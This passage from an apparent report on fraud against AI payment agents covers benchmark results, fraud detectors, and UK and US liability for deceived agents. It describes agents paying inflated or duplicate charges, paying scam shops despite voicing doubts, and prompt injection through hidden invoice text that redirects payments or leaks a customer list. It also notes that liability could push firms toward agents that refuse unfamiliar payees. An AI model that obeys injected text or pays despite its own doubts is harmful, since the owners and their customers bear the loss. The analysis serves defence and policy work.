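| £640 | £2 | More than 1 in 320 |
| £1,000 | £2 | More than 1 in 500 |
| £10,000 | £2 | More than 1 in 5,000 |

For £1,000 invoices, the cost of stopping a fraud depends on which ones the firm reviews. If fraud is as rare as among Faster Payments, calling about every invoice costs about £29,800 per fraud stopped. Calling only about unfamiliar accounts, where about one payment in 600 was fraudulent in the earlier example, costs about £1,200 per fraud stopped. That is slightly more than the £1,000 saved, so the calls would save money if this firm's risk were a little above average or its invoices a little larger.

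Software can make simpler checks on even the smallest payments. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models real digital dollars to spend with simulated sellers. The agents accepted a price above the listed one in 60 of 343 encounters (17.5%). When a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought, they did so in 52 of 108 encounters (48%).

Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it encountered, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. In one task, Sonnet paid the same seller another $0.001 for a document, while Opus bought it from a different seller for $0.010. Sonnet spent less, but it failed and Opus passed because the benchmark counts any duplicate payment as a failure. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little. Chen and colleagues recommend checking prices and receipts before each payment,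 which a program can do without consulting the agent.

### How realistic the benchmark is

Srivastava and Paul generated all the traffic, but they took prices from 1,647 real service operations and failure rates from 1,068 real settlements. Only six agents made those settlements, and one of them made 81.6% of the payments. The benchmark may therefore reflect the behavior of very few agents.

Each type of fraud also has only about 30 cases, so a detection rate could be wrong by 19 percentage points either way. The count of eight undetected types is uncertain too, because the system flagged four of 37 sessions with too many rapid payments, which could easily be chance when it also flags 6.5% of clean sessions.

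The same team wrote the attacks and the detectors. They took some precautions, such as checking that irrelevant features like session length could not identify any fraud. They also weakened their own system in steps and confirmed that the benchmark ranked the versions correctly. These checks make it less likely that the test is trivially easy or broken, but they can't show that real fraudsters behave like the simulated ones.

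More x402 records might not solve the problem. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 136.7 million payments on Base, one of the networks that carry x402. About 21% were provably fictitious, such as wallets paying themselves, and another 64% stayed within linked groups of wallets. Only 15% may have reached an independent party. A fraud model trained on the raw records would mostly learn how operators move money between their own wallets.

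### A framework tested without a deceived agent

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) reports much higher detection rates for a system that combines past behaviour with rules about what an agent may do. The data came from a public set of 1.3 million artificial card transactions, not from customers of American Express, where Ogunsusi manages credit and fraud risk.

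Ogunsusi assigned these transactions to 1,422 simulated agents and added 12,317 attack transactions. The agents were extra columns in a table of card payments, which gave each one an identity, a trust score, a spending limit and a permitted scope. No language model made a purchase or read a fraudulent message, so the test did not involve deceiving an agent.

The system caught every case in which an agent acted outside its scope or misused delegated authority. This is much like the false-identity check in Gordon AI's benchmark, because the simulation breaks a rule that the system checks. For compromised agents, a category that includes manipulated and stolen ones, the detection rate was 72%. The final policy automatically approved 27% of their payments. Even these cases don't measure deception, since the simulated payments contain nothing an agent read or believed.

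Adding behavioural information raised the average F1 score from 0.52 to 0.67, and adding the agent's attributes raised it only to 0.69. The behavioural information included the time of day, the time since the last purchase and how much the amount differed from past spending. It described artificial cardholders, whose fraudulent transactions were more common late at night. A real agent might buy things at night because its user told it to, so using the time of day to detect fraud could cause false alarms.

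### What changes when software pays

Much of the evidence banks use to detect fraud comes from how a person uses a device. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* lists typing speed and mouse movement among the signals that are weakening or disappearing. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* adds that speed is no longer a reliable warning sign, because an authorised agent can make hundreds of payments in seconds. Both companies sell payment or fraud services, but their basic point is sound, since an agent that pays through a direct software connection has no typing speed to measure.

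An agent can also be hard to distinguish from its user. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, had built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that his bank's systems would detect that the agents' activity wasn't his own.

Banks could probably improve on this when agents use a web browser. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that typing, scrolling and mouse movement reliably separated seven browsing agents from people. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) identified every agent in its test using only two behavioural features. The signal came from the tool that controlled the browser, not from the agent's decision-making, so it would look the same whether or not somebody had deceived the agent.

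| Signal | When a person pays | When an agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and mouse movement | Helps confirm who is using the device | Absent, or reveals only that software is paying |
| Many rapid payments | Suspicious | Often normal |
| Identical small amounts at regular times | May suggest a script | Normal for a metered service |
| Departure from past spending | Useful | Useful if the agent's work is steady |
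| New payee | Useful | Useful for regular suppliers, weak for an agent that shops widely |
| Activity in the receiving account | Useful | Just as useful |
| Reason for the payment | Usually missing | Often available in the agent's record |

An agent's past spending helps detect fraud only once there is enough of it. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund note, describes adoption as early and still limited. FICO points out that banks have no baseline yet for normal agent behaviour. A firm whose agent pays the same 20 suppliers every month could build its own baseline fairly quickly, but an agent that buys from a new website every day may never have a stable one.

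Ling and colleagues examined which signs of artificial trading still work when the payers are expected to be bots. Automation and round amounts no longer help, and neither does a shared source of funds, because a legitimate company may fund thousands of agents from one account. Their main remaining test is whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's control. This test exposes companies that pay themselves to inflate their apparent activity, but it can't protect a deceived agent, whose money does reach an outsider.

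An agent may also put its doubts in writing. In the scam website test, Wu and colleagues found that agents raised a concern in 1,433 payment episodes and made the payment anyway in 328 of them. Software could have held those 328 payments until somebody checked the seller. This check would not have helped when agents noticed nothing wrong. Before using it, a firm would also need to measure how often agents voice concerns about honest sellers.

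Banks don't normally receive this reasoning, but payment companies can send them some other evidence. Stripe's *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* describes payment tokens that let an agent use a saved card without seeing its details. These tokens can also carry risk signals. Signed mandates could add a record of what the user approved.

Srivastava and Paul consider the seller's history the largest unused source of evidence, and their own detectors made little use of it. A seller can gradually accustom one agent to higher prices, but a change to its advertised price affects every buyer, so the advertised price is a better reference than the agent's own past payments. On payment systems that fix a quote before taking payment, software could also compare the final charge with the quote and catch some of the overcharging that their system missed.

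For the £640 invoice, the equivalent evidence is the receiving account's history, which looks equally suspicious whether bookkeepers or agents made the payments.

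## Legal analysis: who bears the loss when an agent is deceived

If the agent pays £640 to a fraudster, the owner still owes the timber merchant £640. UK law offers two ways to get the money back from a bank, a refund for an unauthorised payment and the reimbursement rule for authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Their application is fairly clear when a thief steals a password or a fraudster fools a bookkeeper, but any account of how they apply to a deceived agent is mostly prediction.

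### Did the owner authorise the payment?

Under the *Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can consent in advance, in the form they have agreed with the bank. An owner who sets up an agent to pay invoices has therefore consented to some payments, even without seeing the invoices.

RUSI finds the rules unclear about whether a customer who sets up an agent consents only to payments to existing suppliers at verified bank details, or also gives the agent wider discretion to choose whom to pay. An owner who limited the agent to the details on file can argue that the £640 payment fell outside the series of payments they consented to. That argument is weaker if the owner's instruction was "pay invoices under £1,000".

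A bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after learning of it. If the agent's owner denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly. A log showing that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough to prove consent.

But denying consent carries a risk. Customers must take all reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe, and those who fail through gross negligence bear the whole loss. If the owner gave the agent the firm's banking password against the bank's terms, the bank might argue this was gross negligence. The regulations don't mention AI agents, so a court would have to decide.

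The owner is in a stronger position if the agent's provider is a regulated payment initiation service, which sends payment orders to a customer's bank with the customer's explicit consent. Such a firm must not change the payee or amount the customer specified. If it does and the payment is unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer and can recover the money from the firm if the firm is liable. This would help an owner who had named the merchant's old account. It may not help one who let the agent read the payee's details from each invoice, because the agent then changed nothing the owner had specified.

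### Does the reimbursement rule cover deceived software?

The reimbursement rule applies when a fraudster acts dishonestly to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money to the wrong recipient. The small business in the invoice example counts as a consumer, but the rule does not address cases where the fraudster manipulates software. Abbasova argues in her RUSI commentary that the payment may therefore qualify for reimbursement under neither regime. The bank could reject a claim for an unauthorised payment because the owner had delegated the decision, and an APP fraud claim because nobody had deceived the owner.

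A reasonable reply is that the rule already protects small companies, and a fraudster can deceive a company only through somebody who acts for it. If a fraudster fools the bookkeeper, the company is still a victim of APP fraud. A court could treat the agent like the bookkeeper, and "manipulate" describes what hidden text does to software quite well. But a bookkeeper is a person, and the people who wrote the definition almost certainly had people in mind. Abbasova says only that "one can argue" for the gap.

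If the gap exists, it would give owners a reason to routinely approve payments themselves, even without looking at them. The reimbursement rule should apply to an owner who glances at the fraudster's email and approves the payment, because that owner has personally been deceived, but an owner who let the agent decide may get nothing.

| What happened | Possible route to a refund | How settled it is |
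|---|---|---|
| A thief used stolen credentials | Unauthorised payment | Settled |
| A fraudster deceived the owner, who approved the payment | Reimbursement rule | Largely settled, within the rule's limits |
| The owner allowed only accounts on file, and the agent paid another | Unauthorised payment | Arguable |
| The owner allowed any invoice under £1,000 | Possibly neither | Open |

Two law firms expect regulators to act. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* predicts that the reimbursement rule "will likely need to be extended" to agents that fraudsters manipulate through prompt injection or product listings. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) more cautiously treats the rule as an analogy that might indicate how regulators would divide the losses, and warns that banks' total exposure could be large because agents can authorise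 payments so quickly. Neither firm says that the current rule covers a deceived agent.

Pinsent Masons also suggests splitting authorisation into two stages. A regulator would ask whether the user authorised the agent to act within certain limits, such as £100 a month, and then whether each payment stayed within them. This test works well when an agent overspends, but it would leave many deceived users with the loss unless their limits named the payee's account.

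GLEIF (2026), a foundation that runs a global identity scheme for companies, argues that new law is unnecessary because existing law can already allocate liability, but that there is no practical way to prove delegated authority. GLEIF has an interest in that conclusion, and better proof would help only in some cases. It would show whether the owner had restricted the agent to known accounts, but not whether "a consumer" includes the agent. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability.

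### The bank's duty to question an order

An owner who can't use either route might sue the bank for making the payment. The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023) makes such a claim very difficult when the customer gave the order personally. In 2018, criminals persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The couple visited a branch to order each of the two payments, and she confirmed each one when Barclays phoned her. She argued that the bank had a duty to refuse if it had reasonable grounds to believe that somebody was defrauding her.

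The court unanimously disagreed. If the account has enough money and the order is clear, the bank must carry it out promptly, however unwise the payment. Refusing would breach the contract unless the bank and customer had agreed otherwise. The court left the question of whether banks should reimburse victims to regulators, government and Parliament. It let Mrs Philipp pursue a narrower claim that Barclays was too slow in trying to recall the money.

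She had relied on older cases, the best known of which is *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, where a human agent of the customer gave the order. For example, somebody with authority to sign a company's cheques might use them to steal from it. The court said that authority to make payments for a customer does not include authority to defraud them. A bank can usually rely on an agent's apparent authority, meaning that the agent appears entitled to give the order. But if the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that the agent is defrauding the customer, it has to make inquiries before paying. If it doesn't, and the customer had not authorised the payment, the bank can't charge the payment to the customer's account.

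A deceived AI agent fits neither situation well. Software is not a legal person, so a court might treat the agent as a tool the owner uses to give orders. The £640 payment would then be the owner's order, as in *Philipp*, and the bank would have been right to make it. A court might instead focus on the owner never having chosen the fraudster's account, which makes the case look more like *Quincecare*. However, the human agent in cases like *Quincecare* was stealing from the customer, whereas the AI agent was trying to pay the customer's supplier. An honest bookkeeper who falls for the same invoice is a much closer comparison. The bookkeeper has authority to pay suppliers and uses it badly, and the principle that nobody authorises an agent to steal from them doesn't obviously cover an honest mistake.

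The owner's best argument would again be an explicit limit. The court's reasoning depends on what the customer actually authorised, so an agent that pays an account outside its instructions may lack authority even though it isn't dishonest. The bank could reply that the agent appeared to have authority, and that reply would be strong if the bank had never seen the limit. It would be weaker if the bank had received a signed mandate naming the merchant's existing account. But the test under the regulations is whether the payer consented, and their provisions on consent don't mention apparent authority, so a claim could fail under the older principles and still succeed under the regulations.

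This reasoning could hinder monitoring, because a bank worried about liability might prefer not to receive agents' logs. A bank's duty to inquire depends on what it has reason to suspect, and the logs would sometimes give it evidence of fraud that it now lacks, such as a record showing that an account number came from white text on an invoice.

### US law and the card networks

US law may leave even more of the loss with the user. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, but according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), that limit may not apply when a consumer gives a card or login details to another person who then makes payments the consumer did not intend. The association concludes that consumers could also have to bear losses from an agent's mistakes.

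The treatment of human helpers is existing law, but extending it to AI agents is a prediction by a trade body whose members would benefit from it. Software isn't "another person", though the company that runs it might be. Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens told US customers in November that they are responsible for what an outside agent does in their accounts. These statements don't determine what the law requires, but they may discourage customers from making claims.

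The major card networks voluntarily go beyond the law by promising cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions and giving them additional rights to reverse a charge, known as chargebacks, according to the Consumer Bankers Association. Merchants pay for these protections through fees. Agents looking for lower costs might move purchases to newer payment systems, such as those based on stablecoins, that lack the same protections. The choice of card can also matter, because credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

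A promise to cover unauthorised purchases doesn't settle which of an agent's purchases count as unauthorised. Mastercard's *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* acknowledges that traditional assumptions about intent, authentication and liability "no longer hold" when agents act for users. The card networks have responded mainly with tools for identifying agents and recording instructions. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a vetting process for AI companies and payment tokens that only an authorised agent can use. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a record that companies can check for signs of fraud or use to resolve disputes. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that both networks are also working with Ant International on a shared protocol for verifying agents.

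These records would help a customer whose agent bought something against instructions. But if the agent followed its instructions and bought from a fake shop, the same records could prove that the customer authorised the purchase. The customer would then need a different ground for a chargeback, such as goods that never arrived.

Retailers could end up paying for some of these disputes. IXOPAY, a payments technology company, says merchants bear the risk of agents' purchases by default, because card issuers will not share it until they can verify who the agent is and what the customer wanted. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff at online retailers, found that most retailers were preparing for agents but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance to act.

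### The six banks' warning

In September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB published a joint report on shopping agents. Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) quotes the report's warning that consumers fear agents may buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to scams. Consumers were also unsure whether they would be protected or whom to ask for help. The banks identified risks in agents that collect card details and type them into websites, and in agents that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protections.

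The banks want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction and to be more open about how agents make decisions. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), they also want an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do.

The banks also have money at stake. Bain, a consultancy, warns that AI platforms could seriously disrupt banks' and card issuers' profits from online shopping. A payment method with weaker protections may also earn banks less. Pizzolato (2026) points out in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that the banks called for standards when payment companies and other financial technology firms were already moving ahead. Slower adoption, or standards that favour cards, would suit the banks.

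None of this makes the warning wrong. Agents did pay fake shops in the scam website test, and customers who lose money will probably complain to their bank whether or not it is legally liable. But the banks' interest is a reason to judge each proposal separately. An audit trail would help whoever decides a dispute, and it would help a customer who wants to prove that the agent ignored an instruction. A rule against particular payment methods would need evidence that customers lose more with those methods.

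### Who could bear the loss

Besides the user and the banks, there are usually two AI companies that could bear the loss. The developer builds the agent or its underlying model, and the deploying firm offers the agent to users, as an accounting software company might. One company may do both. The merchant is the shop in a purchase and, in the invoice example, the real timber merchant, whose mailbox the fraudster may have broken into.

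| Party | What it can observe | What it can prevent | How liability might distort its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Past dealings, contracts, known phone numbers | Can fix suppliers' accounts in advance and call about changes | Avoids useful agents, or checks far too much |
| Developer | Weaknesses in the model, attacks on many customers | Can train the agent to resist known deceptions | Makes the agent refuse unfamiliar payees |
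| Deploying firm | The agent's record, and payments across its customers | Can enforce payee lists, limits and holds | Demands constant approvals so that it can blame the user |
| Sending bank | The customer's payment history, the name check | Can warn, hold or question | Blocks agents, or avoids seeing their records |
| Receiving bank | Activity in the mule account | Can freeze money and close accounts | Freezes honest accounts that receive unusual payments |
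| Merchant | Its orders, its own mailbox | Can secure its mailbox and check agents' credentials | Turns away customers who use agents |

A common principle in the economics of law is to put a loss on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. For the £640 invoice, that may be the user, who can call the merchant's real phone number to check, but only if the software shows that the account has changed. A deploying firm that never shows the change, or offers no way to lock a supplier's details, takes away an easy way to prevent the loss. If the user always bears the loss, that firm also has little financial reason to improve.

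Some proposals would therefore make AI companies pay. A New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. This would cover an agent that buys a shirt the user told it not to buy, but it might not cover the fraudulent invoice, because the agent's instructions allowed it to pay invoices under £1,000.

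Pinsent Masons raises the possibility of holding developers responsible if the agent's underlying software had a security vulnerability. That test is hard to apply. If David C is right that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, every agent that reads outside text is vulnerable, and the developer would be liable for every successful attack. A court or regulator would need a standard for how much resistance is enough. And if the invoice gives the false bank details in ordinary visible type, the fraudster has not exploited a software flaw.

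Liability can also lead companies to refuse payments that their customers need. Suppose a deploying firm earns 20p per invoice and has to refund every fraud. In the earlier example, one in 600 payments to unfamiliar accounts was fraudulent, so refunds would cost the firm about £1.07 on average for each such payment of £640. Checking by phone would cost £2. The firm loses money either way, so unless it can charge more, it will refuse to pay unfamiliar accounts. But the owner may urgently need timber from a new supplier and might gladly have paid £2 for the call.

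Sharing the loss reduces the pressure to refuse, but it also weakens each party's incentive to prevent fraud. If all six parties split the £640 equally, each would expect to lose about 18p on such a payment. None of them would spend 50p on a check that reliably stopped the fraud, even though it would save the group £1.07 on average. This favours splitting the loss between a few parties with real control. The best available precedent is the UK rule that receiving banks bear half the loss, which seems to have led some of them to invest in detection sooner.

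Private contracts could divide losses sooner than legislation could. Freshfields suggests that banks agree to share risk with agent developers. The Consumer Bankers Association prefers private network rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks, and thinks US legislation is unlikely in the short term. But a contract between a bank and a developer doesn't bind the bank that holds the mule account, and a small business has little power to negotiate with banks or developers.

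Some companies are already turning agents away. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that major US banks are detecting and removing outside agents. *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that Amazon announced a block on Meta's Muse agent at about the time of the six banks' warning. Liability can't be the whole explanation, because US banks may not owe refunds for agents' mistakes and Amazon competes with other companies for shoppers' attention. RUSI notes that Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, has warned customers about both "rogue agents" and a "liability transfer".

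British banks have less freedom to refuse. They must treat an order from a regulated payment initiation service like one from the customer, unless they have objective reasons not to. They can block such a service only for justified, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access. These rules don't protect an agent that logs in with the customer's own password. Freshfields thinks banks' duties to customers could in some cases mean restricting agents altogether.

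### Harms that nobody can refund

Suppose the email asks the agent to send the firm's customer list instead of £640. The agent may have permission to read the list and send email, so this too could be a permitted action. The payment rules don't apply here. Under data protection law, the firm would probably be the controller, which decides how to use the personal data, and the agent's provider would be a processor, which handles the data on the firm's behalf. Freshfields explains that the controller is typically primarily liable, but a processor that acts outside its authority may count as a controller and become primarily liable.

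That raises the same problem as the invoice. If a stranger deceives the agent into sending the list, the provider could say its agent was answering email as the firm had asked, and the firm could say it never authorised anyone to send its customers' details to a criminal. Freshfields discusses this rule for data in general but doesn't say how it would apply to a deceived agent.

The remedy for a leaked customer list is much weaker than for a payment, because a bank can refund exactly £640 but nobody can undo the leak. The victims are the firm's customers, who did not choose the agent and may not know that it exists. The harm is also hard to value, especially if somebody uses the data for fraud years later. And there may be no equivalent of the receiving bank, a regulated company that can freeze what the criminal has received and pay half the loss.

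The argument for making a party that can see or stop the harm liable still applies, because the prospect of paying compensation could persuade a deploying firm to hold outgoing files for a check. The argument that liability compensates victims applies poorly here, so it matters more to stop the action beforehand. Regulators are starting to take that approach with payments. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) reports that Singapore's central bank wants banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before it moves money. A deceived agent could pass all three checks.
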